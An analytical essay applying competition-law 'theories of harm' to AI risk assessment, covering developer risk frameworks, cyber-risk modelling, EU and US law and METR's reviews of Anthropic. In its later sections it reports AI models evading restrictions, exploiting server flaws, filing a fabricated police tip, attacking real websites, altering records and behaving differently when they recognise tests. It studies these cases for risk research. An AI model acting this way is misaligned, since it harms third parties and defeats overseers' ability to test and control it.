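### Scenarios under the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out a more formal process. Developers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security, which is for the most powerful models, takes a developer from identifying risks to deciding whether they are acceptable:

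1. The developer identifies the risks from its model. It always has to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model.
2. It writes scenarios for each risk, describing how the harm could come about.
3. It collects evidence by testing the model and from other sources, such as research and past incidents.
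4. It builds a risk model from the scenarios and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
5. It compares the result with limits it has already set, allows a safety margin, and decides whether to go ahead.

A scenario in this process is quite close to a theory of harm. But the developer chooses how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, and it can express its estimates in words rather than numbers. For example, "A criminal uses the model to attack a power grid; probability low, severity high" would be very hard to disprove.

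METR (2025) has written a sample policy for an imaginary developer, based mainly on this chapter. OpenAI published a real policy, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026, partly as a public summary of how it follows the Code. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It is still developing an approach to manipulation, for which it thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand.

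When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records its reasons and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". This is almost a requirement to state what would refute the argument. A condition such as "outsiders get the model to score twice as high as we did" would be easy to check, but "significant changes in the threat landscape" would be hard to check.

The two OpenAI documents also define severe harm differently. In the *Preparedness Framework*, it means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the newer document, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements, the risks include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would count only under the newer definition. Readers can still see where each threshold is, which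 they could not do with Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming.

### Putting numbers on each step

A risk model for cyberattacks can be as simple as

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose 100 criminal groups each try five attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim £1 million. The expected damage is £10 million a year. If a new AI model raises the number of groups to 150, the attempts to eight each, and the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises to £36 million a year, although none of these three figures has doubled. The hacking template by Goemans and colleagues, which measures only skill, could miss most of this increase.

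Critics can also use the calculation to identify which assumption they dispute. For example, if the model attracted no new criminals, the estimate would drop to £24 million. Researchers can study a disagreement about recruitment by counting active groups.

Uncertainty multiplies in the same way. If each of the three figures might stay the same or double, the damage could be anywhere from £10 million to £80 million. Modellers often handle this with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a value for each figure from its plausible range, calculates the damage, and repeats this thousands of times. The results indicate the range of outcomes and how likely each is.

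SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, took this approach in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). It built nine risk models, each for a different kind of cyberattack, and divided each attack into steps using a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. It then estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attacked, how often they succeeded, and how much damage they did. Some estimates came from human experts using the Delphi method and others from language models simulating experts. Both kinds of estimate required judging what a given score on two sets of hacking tests would mean for real attacks.

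The results suggested that AI makes attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets, for reasons that varied between the nine models. The researchers say their estimates are very uncertain, but argue that publishing them in detail lets other experts find exactly where they disagree. That seems right, although getting from test scores to real attacks still requires judgement. The method also needs tests that the best AI models have not yet mastered, so it would share the problem Anthropic has with its own tests.

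Developers often express likelihood in words instead. In the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the eight main claims in the argument about misaligned models include two such estimates. The first is that severe misalignment that is pervasive and unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". The second is that, if it exists, safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. If "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance of a catastrophe by this route is 0.8% if "very unlikely" means 2%, and 4% if it means 10%. Two readers could therefore accept both claims and reach estimates that differ by a factor of five.

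A strength of the report is that Anthropic explicitly claims "Threat modeling is sufficient", which most developers assume without saying so. A critic can then challenge the claim by describing a route to disaster that Anthropic has missed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the report as a whole, calling it odd to leave cyber risks out of the core threat models.

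### Compared with what?

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes several baselines for measuring how much risk a model adds. A developer can compare its model with human performance, the world at some earlier date, its own previous model, or a competitor's model. In October 2025, they found that at least six companies' safety policies referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. Some of those policies have since changed, but the April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

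The argument for using competitors as the baseline is that a company achieves little by guarding its model if a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's. OpenAI says it may relax its safeguards in this situation, but only if it rigorously confirms the facts and judges that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

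Williams and colleagues show that this argument holds only under several conditions. The terrorist has to know about the other model and be able to switch to it easily. He also has to gain nothing from using both, although two models with different strengths may be more useful together. The argument is even weaker for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in a million, a second chatbot with the same fault will harm additional people. And if two models each carry an independent 1% risk of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%.

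The company also needs to know how capable its competitor's model is and how well it is protected. Competitors keep much of this secret, and a company that would save money by relaxing its own safeguards has a reason to conclude that theirs are weak. A competition authority that needed similar information could demand it from the firms.

Meta's 2025 policy used an especially strict counterfactual test, under which a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models, each could argue that the other's model would have caused the catastrophe anyway. Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two is enough to cause it. Removing any one mine would not have prevented the cancer, but courts in some countries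 would hold all five liable.

A baseline that moves with the market can also make every release look harmless. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack was 1% a year before generative AI, and developers accept any release that adds no more than 0.25 percentage points. Ten models are released in turn, each adding 0.2 points. If each developer compares its model with the world just before the release, all ten pass, and the annual chance of a catastrophe triples to 3%. If they all use the world before generative AI as the baseline, the second release fails because it brings the total increase to 0.4 points.

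Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect. They also describe a faster version, in which one careless company lowers its safeguards and the others follow. European transport regulators require a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Their standard therefore rises as transport gets safer, whereas the standard for AI falls when developers compare themselves with the least protected model.

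Merger control is vulnerable to the same effect. The five largest digital firms made more than 400 acquisitions. Each may have changed the market little from the day before, even if together they removed a lot of potential competition.

A fixed baseline has its own drawback. When the tenth developer makes its decision, the risk is already 2.8%, and withholding its model would only prevent a rise to 3%. Measured against the old baseline, its release would appear to add two percentage points, most of which came from other companies. The fixed baseline measures the total risk AI has added, and the moving one measures how much this release would add. A decision-maker needs both figures, and according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report covers both kinds of risk.

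### What is usually missing

A threat model doesn't specify who has to prove what, but developers partly address this elsewhere in their policies. OpenAI and Google have both treated models as having crossed a threshold when they could not rule out that the models had done so, although each company judges its own evidence.

The table compares a typical threat model with a theory of harm and lists some of the exceptions.

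| Element | Theory of harm | Typical AI threat model | AI examples that go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | The merging firms | Present, such as a novice or a misaligned model | SaferAI estimates how many attackers there would be |
| Route | How the merger would weaken competition | Present, in varying detail | SaferAI breaks attacks into steps |
| Damage | Higher prices, lower quality or less choice | Present, but often without a figure | OpenAI gives numbers of casualties and dollars |
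| Counterfactual | The market without the merger | Often missing or inconsistent | OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 for biological weapons; Google uses a world without generative AI for misuse |
| Prediction that could fail | For example, that many customers would switch between the merging firms | Usually missing, because a threshold is a definition | SaferAI predicts how test scores translate into attacks; Anthropic expects AI to double the pace of progress |
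| Who must prove it | The authority | Usually nobody | OpenAI must confirm that a competitor's safeguards are weaker before it relaxes its own |

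## What would a theory of harm for an AI system contain, and what would refute it?

A theory of harm for an AI system would describe one way the system could cause a specific kind of damage, and estimate how much worse that damage would be with the system than without it. It would also name a finding that would refute it, which few AI threat models do.

Nobody seems to have published a template for an AI system's theory of harm, so the one below is an original adaptation of the method used in competition law. Writing that combines competition law and AI safety tends to be about other questions, such as how far competition law should let AI companies cooperate on safety (*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025).

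The closest existing practice is probably the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how the reviewers treated the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth as a theory, and tested it by searching for counter-examples and checking the literature the developer had cited.

That theory was about why a model is safe, whereas a theory of harm would have to explain how somebody could get hurt.

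### The template

| Field | Question for the author | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | How would the system lead to the harm, step by step? | Past incidents, experts' accounts of similar attacks |
| Counterfactual | What would happen without this system? | Trials with existing tools, tests of competitors' models |
| Ability | Could an attacker, or the model itself, carry out each step? | Capability tests and trials |
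| Incentive | Would the attacker, or the model, do it? | Attackers' costs and gains, or how often the model misbehaves when it can |
| Effect | How much more damage would follow, once defenders have responded? | Records of attacks and losses |
| Evidence for and against | What do people already know about each step? | All of these, including results that don't suit the author |
| Finding that would end it | What result would make the author withdraw the theory? | A stated measure, number and date |

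Ability corresponds to what a particular kind of attacker could do with the model as released, including its safeguards, which may differ from what the model itself is capable of. A model that can write working attack code but refuses almost every criminal who asks for it adds less ability than its test scores suggest. It adds a lot more if one criminal finds a way past the refusals and sells the method to the others. Anyone writing a theory of harm therefore has to specify which attackers and safeguards it assumes.

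In a merger, the firm that could shut out a rival is also the firm that would profit from doing so. When people misuse an AI system, the capability comes from the model but the motive comes from the attacker, so a theory of harm needs evidence about people as well as software. For criminals, that evidence can be a calculation of what an attack would cost and how much money it would bring in. Terrorists are harder to predict this way, so the evidence would have to come from what terrorist groups have written, bought and tried.

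Developers have incentives too, because they pay for the safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and many potential harms fall on third parties. An author who assumes that the safeguards will stay in place should therefore explain why the developer would keep paying for them.

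If the model itself would cause the harm, "incentive" is an imprecise word, since a model earns nothing from its actions. The author can instead estimate the model's tendency to cause the harm, meaning how often it does so when it has the chance. Researchers can measure this without settling whether the model wants anything.

### More criminal intrusions

Suppose a new model is good at finding weaknesses in company networks. The theory of harm is that criminal groups will use it to carry out more damaging intrusions than they could with their existing tools. All figures in this example are invented.

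Without the model, criminals make 200 attempts a year and 2% of them succeed. Each success costs the victim £4 million, so four successes cost £16 million. The author expects 5% of attempts to succeed with the model, which would mean ten successes and £40 million. The calculation is

extra damage = (successes with the model − successes without it) × loss per success = (10 − 4) × £4 million = £24 million a year.

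Researchers could test the ability step, the rise in the success rate from 2% to 5%, in a trial. They could recruit people with roughly the skills of a criminal group, give half of them the model and the other half only existing tools, and have them attack realistic copies of company networks. If the trial showed that the model raised the success rate by at most one percentage point, there would be no more than six successes a year, and the extra damage would be at most £8 million.

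The trial would have to be large because so few attempts succeed. Even if the model made no difference, each group would need roughly 2,400 attempts for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise from 2% to 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Researchers could use fewer attempts by testing a stage of the attack that succeeds more often. If people normally complete that stage 40% of the time, about 75 attempts per group would be enough to rule out the same proportional rise, to 60%. But the researchers would then have to argue that results for one stage carry over to whole attacks, a weakness shared by safety cases that rely on proxy tasks.

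If the theory predicted damage of at least £10 million a year, the £8 million limit from the trial refutes it, provided that criminals still make only 200 attempts. If it predicted only "serious" damage, the author could decide afterwards that £8 million is serious.

They may well make more. This table gives the extra damage per year, compared with the £16 million that criminals would cause without the model.

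| Attempts a year with the model | 2% succeed | 3% succeed | 5% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | £0 | £8 million | £24 million |
| 300 | £8 million | £20 million | £44 million |
| 400 | £16 million | £32 million | £64 million |

The trial rules out a 5% success rate but doesn't establish the number of attempts. At a 3% success rate, the extra damage passes £10 million once there are 217 attempts, an increase of less than 9%. Rejecting the theory because of the trial alone would therefore depend heavily on the assumption that attempts won't rise slightly.

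Whether criminal groups attack more often depends on their incentive, which the author can estimate much as a competition authority estimates a merged firm's. Suppose a successful intrusion earns a group £1 million in ransom, and a group without its own experts has to spend £35,000 on each attempt. An attempt brings in £20,000 on average at a 2% success rate and £30,000 at 3%, neither of which covers the cost, so these groups have no financial reason to attack. At 5% it brings in £50,000, which gives them a reason to start.

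The trial therefore seems to refute the claim about incentive as well. But if the model also cut the cost of an attempt to £15,000, attempts would be profitable even at a 2% success rate, so the researchers should record how much time and money each attempt takes. Evidence that criminal groups are mostly short of people to negotiate ransoms and launder the money could weaken the theory, because cheaper intrusions might then not lead to many more intrusions.

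A complete version of the theory would end by stating what results would lead its author to withdraw it, for example if the success rate in trials is 3% or lower and investigators count no more than 216 attempts in the year after release. If attempts were already increasing before the release, the author would also need to write down how many to expect without the model.

### Checking the effect against real attacks

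Data on real attacks are much messier than data from a trial. Many victims never report an intrusion, so nobody has a full count of attempts or losses. But security researchers keep public lists of software flaws and of those that attackers have exploited. If AI helps more criminals break into companies, the number of exploited flaws should probably rise.

Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reports that the bodies that assign numbers to software flaws recorded more than 100,000 between January and mid-November 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025. The figures come from the security firm VulnCheck, which thinks researchers found most of these flaws with the help of AI. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which comes to 1,363 flaws so far in 2026. At that share, attackers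 would have exploited about 670 of the 48,150 flaws recorded in 2025, so the number exploited would have roughly doubled.

This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that AI helped the criminals. AI may instead have helped researchers find and publish many more flaws, and criminals may have exploited the same small share of them, with the same methods, as before. AI would still be responsible for the increase, but keeping criminals away from the model would do little to stop it. The number could also have risen without AI if criminals had become more active or investigators had got better at noticing attacks.

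Some evidence favours the explanation that AI has mostly helped researchers. *Les failles de sécurité détectées par l'IA ne s'avèrent pas plus faciles* describes a VulnCheck study in which attackers had exploited 1.3% of the flaws found by AI, about the same share as for flaws found in other ways. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI had so far helped research more than exploitation. AI has also increased the amount of attack code that people post online, which might help criminals. But Peterson (2026), who reviews such code for VulnCheck, found in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that AI-generated fakes were common. When his team rejected a posting, the usual reason was that it contained no attack code.

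*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) gives attackers' use of AI a larger role. It concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace at which vulnerabilities are both discovered and exploited. But Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that Google's security researchers call it only "possible" that attackers are using AI to turn published fixes into attacks more quickly.

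One of Google's examples is a flaw in BeyondTrust software that an AI research agent found. Within four days of its disclosure, one group of attackers was exploiting it, and by the seventh day five more groups were doing so. But the attackers could have moved that fast with or without AI.

A criminal with a good AI model should need less time to write an attack, so speed is another possible test. Cornelißen reports that the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But a flood of new flaws could lower the median even if attackers worked no faster, because more of the flaws available to exploit would be recent. Following the flaws published in each year for the same length of time would be fairer, and the website Zero Day Clock does this for attacks within 90 days of publication.

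The lists also differ on how much exploitation has grown. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports figures from Talos, Cisco's security research unit. Recorded flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by only 37%, which implies that the exploited share fell by about a third. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so its monthly rate rose by about two thirds. The monthly rate in Zero Day Clock's count, which combines several lists, rose by just under a fifth.

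Zero Day Clock deliberately does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number recorded. More organisations can now issue the official numbers that identify flaws, so the total has grown partly because more people are filing records. The steady 1.4% is therefore a share of a total whose meaning has changed somewhat.

Microsoft's monthly updates show that the number of flaws discovered can far exceed the number exploited. Dontje (2026), in *There's only so much code*, counts 975 flaws in the September 2026 update and 1,415 in October's, up from an average of 100 a month before June. Attackers had exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October ones, according to Hinton, though such early counts miss later attacks.

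None of these lists counts intrusions, either. They gain one entry whether a criminal uses a flaw against 5,000 companies or a spy uses it once. The 2026 figures therefore support the theory only weakly. A fall in the number of exploited flaws would have counted against it. There was no fall, but that is also consistent with several other explanations.

A stronger test would use something that only this theory predicts. If AI lets more groups carry out intrusions, investigators should find more attacks by groups that previously lacked the skill. If experienced groups were responsible for nearly all of the increase in attacks, the theory would be wrong as written, even if total damage had doubled.

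### A model that gets around restrictions

In the second theory, a model causes harm without a criminal being involved. While working on a task, it runs into a restriction, gets around it instead of stopping, and damages somebody else's computer system before anyone notices. The counterfactual is the same work done by an earlier model or by a person. People also get around restrictions at work, so only damage beyond the counterfactual counts.

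Leading models can find and exploit software flaws, so many of them could do this. It is harder to show that a model tends to do it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) provides some evidence from tests and the company's own use of Claude. In some cases Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

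The false police tip could have wasted detectives' time, though filling in a form may sound the least technical of these actions. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, in which it made up a memory of seeing someone who matched the description.

The October cases show that the tendency exists. They count against the effect step, at least so far, because Anthropic found that they had minimal impact on the outside world. They do not show how often Claude meets a restriction and stops, which is needed to calculate a rate of evasion. A count of all Claude's conversations would not help much, since most probably involve no restriction worth evading.

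Researchers could measure the rate directly by setting a model 3,000 tasks in which an ordinary restriction blocks the quickest solution and the model has the means to get around it. If the model never gets around the restriction, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. This follows from a rule of thumb that when something never happens in *n* independent trials, the upper limit on its rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3 ÷ *n*.

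The author could treat that result as refuting the theory, but should consider scale first. If models met such restrictions a million times a year, an evasion rate just under 1 in 1,000 would still allow almost 1,000 evasions. Their importance depends on how many do any damage, so the test for refuting the theory should cover both the evasion rate and the damage.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic cut off web access in all its internal tests after the October findings. This was a sensible precaution, but it also removed the conditions in which the behaviour had been discovered. Anthropic can still test models on copies of websites, though a model may be able to tell a copy from the real site.

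In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic also makes nearly the opposite argument, that its models of summer 2025 do not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. The October incidents don't contradict this, because the report covers earlier models and is about catastrophes, and a false police tip is far from a catastrophe. Models could sometimes damage other people's systems and still be very unlikely to cause a disaster. Before concluding that a theory of harm and a safety case disagree, a reader has to check that both are about the same harm.

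### Theories about catastrophes

Nobody can responsibly test a theory of catastrophic harm by waiting for the catastrophe, so tests have to target the intermediate steps. Disproving one necessary step is enough to refute the theory. Suppose the theory is that a model will help untrained people cause a pandemic. If a good trial shows that untrained people with the model still can't do the laboratory work, the theory fails for that model and those people, without anyone having to release anything dangerous.

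A theory about a catastrophe may also imply smaller harms that people can count. For instance, an author might put the chance of a £1 billion cyberattack at 1% a year because they expect a model to cause ten extra intrusions a year and one intrusion in 1,000 to do that much damage. Investigators could look for the ten extra intrusions now. They could also compare the one in 1,000 figure with records of past intrusions, but this is a weaker check because AI might change the rate.

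The same approach can work for models that evade human control. Anthropic's alignment researchers have collected cases in which AI agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human who was acting for them. They wanted "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models", so that developers could measure similar failures. If models had thousands of opportunities to act this way and rarely did, that would be strong evidence against a theory that predicts such behaviour.

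Evidence about the steps can refute a theory of harm, but it cannot confirm the final step, so a theory that passes every test is still a forecast. Decision-makers may have to act on it anyway. *Synthetic futures and competition law* describes regulators who intervene before harm appears or scientists agree, because they fear that waiting would make a threat difficult and costly to contain. The danger of waiting is a good reason to act early, but it does not make the theory more likely to be true.

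Some theories imply no smaller harms. A model might behave perfectly until it was capable enough to succeed in turning against its developers. Good behaviour before that point would not be evidence either way, because a trustworthy model would behave the same.

Even this theory has a step that can fail, since the model would need to hide its intentions and judge when to act. Google DeepMind's inability case tests for roughly these skills. The theory does not apply until models have them, and after that, tests of behaviour can do little to refute it, so researchers would have to look for evidence in the models' internal workings. A decision-maker should know whether a model has these skills before giving the theory much weight.

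### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell when it is in a test may behave better there than elsewhere, which weakens any reassuring result. If the model recognised 90% of the 3,000 tasks with restrictions as tests, and behaved well for that reason, only the other 300 would be informative. If nothing went wrong in those 300, the upper limit on the rate would be 3 ÷ 300, or 1 in 100, ten times as high as it first appeared.

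Models can also make the opposite mistake and take a real environment for a simulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes hacking exercises in which Anthropic's models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the open internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. A model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would otherwise refuse, so bad behaviour in a test can be misleading too.

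Anthropic tested this explanation by editing the record of an incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. It reports that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, although the model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. The false belief was therefore probably not the whole explanation. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

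Editing the record in this way is the best available response to the problem of models recognising tests. Researchers can run the same task in several versions, from obviously artificial to very realistic, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it evades restrictions equally often in all of them, recognition probably matters little. If it behaves much better in the artificial versions, researchers should rely on the realistic ones and on records of actual use. This works less well as models improve, because even the most realistic test researchers can build may contain clues that it is a test.

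The intrusion theory is less exposed to this problem because its trial measures what people achieve with the model's help. A model that recognised the practice networks could still hold back, so researchers should check whether it gives equally good advice about real ones.

### Replacing a refuted theory

Someone who proposes a theory of harm for an AI system can, like a competition authority, replace a refuted version with a slightly different one. If the trial shows that the model barely raises criminals' success rate, they may answer that the real danger is more attempts, attacks on small firms, or the next model. Any of these may be true, but someone who can keep switching theories never has to give up the general idea that the model is dangerous.

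The best reply is to register predictions before a trial, as medical researchers do. The theory's author would publish what the researchers will measure, what result would refute the theory, when they should have the result, and who will judge it. The intrusion theory might then read: "By the end of 2027, a trial with at least 2,400 attempts in each group will show that the model raises the success rate by more than one percentage point." If this prediction failed, the author could still propose a new theory, but readers would see that it was new and that the old one had been wrong.

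Registering probabilities would also help. Suppose the author gives a 15% chance that the model causes serious harm through higher success rates, 10% through more attempts and 5% through faster attacks, and assumes that no two of these can occur together, for a total of 30%. If the trial rules out harm through higher success rates, the total should fall to about 18%, which is the remaining 15 points divided by the 85 that are still possible. The author can keep arguing for the other two versions, but can no longer claim to be as worried as before.

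Registering a prediction is worth little if it would probably come true anyway. A prediction in January 2026 that attackers would exploit more flaws that year would apparently have been right, but on Zero Day Clock's figures the number had also risen in three of the previous four years. A prediction that inexperienced groups would account for a growing share of intrusions would have been much riskier, and so better evidence if it had come true.

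## Would outsiders find AI risk arguments easier to contest?

A clearly written theory of harm gives critics specific claims to dispute, but competition cases are contestable largely because of the institutions around them. The authority can make a company hand over documents, the company can see the case against it and reply, and a court can annul the decision. As of December 2026, the EU has versions of all three for frontier AI, but they mainly give rights to the regulator and the developer.

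A right to see the file would do little for an AI developer, which both makes the argument and knows the most about the system. The people who need information are researchers, customers, competitors and anyone who might get hurt.

Outsiders who contest AI risk arguments resemble Impala, the association of independent record labels that went to court over the European Commission's clearance of the Sony and Bertelsmann merger. But Impala had an official decision to challenge. No authority decides that a frontier model is safe enough to release, so an outsider who disagrees with a developer's risk assessment has no decision to appeal.

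### What the law requires

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) explains that the Act presumes a model has the high-impact capabilities needed for this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The developer of such a model has to test it, assess and reduce its risks, keep it secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

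For a developer, enforcement of the EU's AI rules is fairly close to a competition case. The AI Office can demand documents from the developer. If they are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. The Commission can order the developer to restrict or withdraw a model and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond, and the EU's courts can cancel or change the fine.

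Outsiders have limited means to contest a developer's risk arguments. A company that builds products on a model can complain to the AI Office, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a risk, but the Office decides what to do. Developers that have signed the Code of Practice send the Office a report on each model. They have to publish a summary only if it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the summary can leave out sensitive material. The Code also requires independent assessors under certain conditions, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little agreement on what outside assessments should cover or how developers should disclose and act on the results.

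California's SB 53 makes more information about AI risk public. Frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

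SB 53 also settles two questions that developers have often left open. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It also applies a counterfactual test by excluding information from a model if people can find it in much the same form from a source other than this kind of AI model.

The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only California's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Members of the public can report a safety incident, and the law protects employees who warn of a danger. But weak reasoning in a risk assessment is not necessarily a false statement, and someone who objects to it cannot force anyone to respond.

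New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days. It also creates a supervisory office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

| Law | Who receives the risk assessment | Who can act on a weak one | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mainly the AI Office | The Commission, which may receive complaints and alerts | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
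| SB 53 | The public, in summary; a state office for internal use | The attorney general, if the developer misled people or broke its own framework | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | The public, in summary; a new state office | The attorney general | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

None of these laws makes a developer wait for approval, so an AI developer can release a model while the AI Office is still reading the report. By contrast, companies that notify a merger to the European Commission normally cannot complete it until the Commission clears it, so the argument about harm takes place before the merger is completed.

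People who have suffered harm may be able to sue. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary safety standards already matter in American negligence cases, because courts ask what practice would have been reasonable, and that may be stricter than common practice. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court found that the owner had breached its duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. A lawsuit can also force a company to produce documents that researchers could not get by asking. However, a plaintiff can sue only after being harmed, and must then show that the model caused the harm.

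### Anthropic's reports and METR's reviews

Most outsiders who assess AI companies have to work from public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that developers who do share private information can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Anthropic and METR have the best-documented arrangement of this kind.

Anthropic (2025) published a report arguing that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model was very low, and asked METR to review it as a "pilot of a potential future accountability process". Little depended on the outcome, because the model had not reached the threshold at which Anthropic expected to need such an argument. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could judge what had been withheld from the public. Both organisations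 revised their documents during the process.

By March 2026 the reviews were more critical. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because the model might have recognised them as tests and because they had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer can reasonably consider this evidence, but Anthropic could not have had it when it decided to release the model.

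The fullest exchange was about the claim in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic's older tests had become too easy to be useful, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial survey question was whether the model, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so.

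METR found that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The result would have looked the same whether all 16 employees thought the chance was 40% or zero. METR also noted that the survey's title and wording might have encouraged reassuring answers. Anthropic had individually contacted the five people who initially gave a less reassuring answer to clarify what they meant. METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had pressured them, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

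One of the five never directly answered the question afterwards, but Anthropic had counted that person among those who thought the model fell short. The accurate result was 15 out of 16, with one answer missing. The error matters little by itself, but only someone with access to Anthropic's correspondence about the survey could have found it.

METR's other main objection was to Anthropic's reasoning that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate AI research. METR replied that the harm did not require full automation. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously. A competition authority would call this a dispute about a necessary condition, and anyone who read the public report could have raised the objection.

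METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any risky field of science. Because it expected Anthropic to correct the description of the survey, METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed the correction, and recommended the first. Readers could see what the criticism had changed, and the objections to the survey's design and to the reasoning remained in both versions.

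Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's publication of any of this, but it did not use that right and made no redactions. It had the same rights over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October 2026 review of its next risk report, and again removed nothing.

### What changed when METR saw more

Access was much better in the next review. From August to October 2026, METR could see test scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and could interview Anthropic's researchers. According to Brinsa's commentary on the results, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

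METR used this access to check a claim about Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which is a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic wrote in its public report in August that AI was speeding up its work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. Anthropic gave a central estimate slightly below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that the overall factor might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

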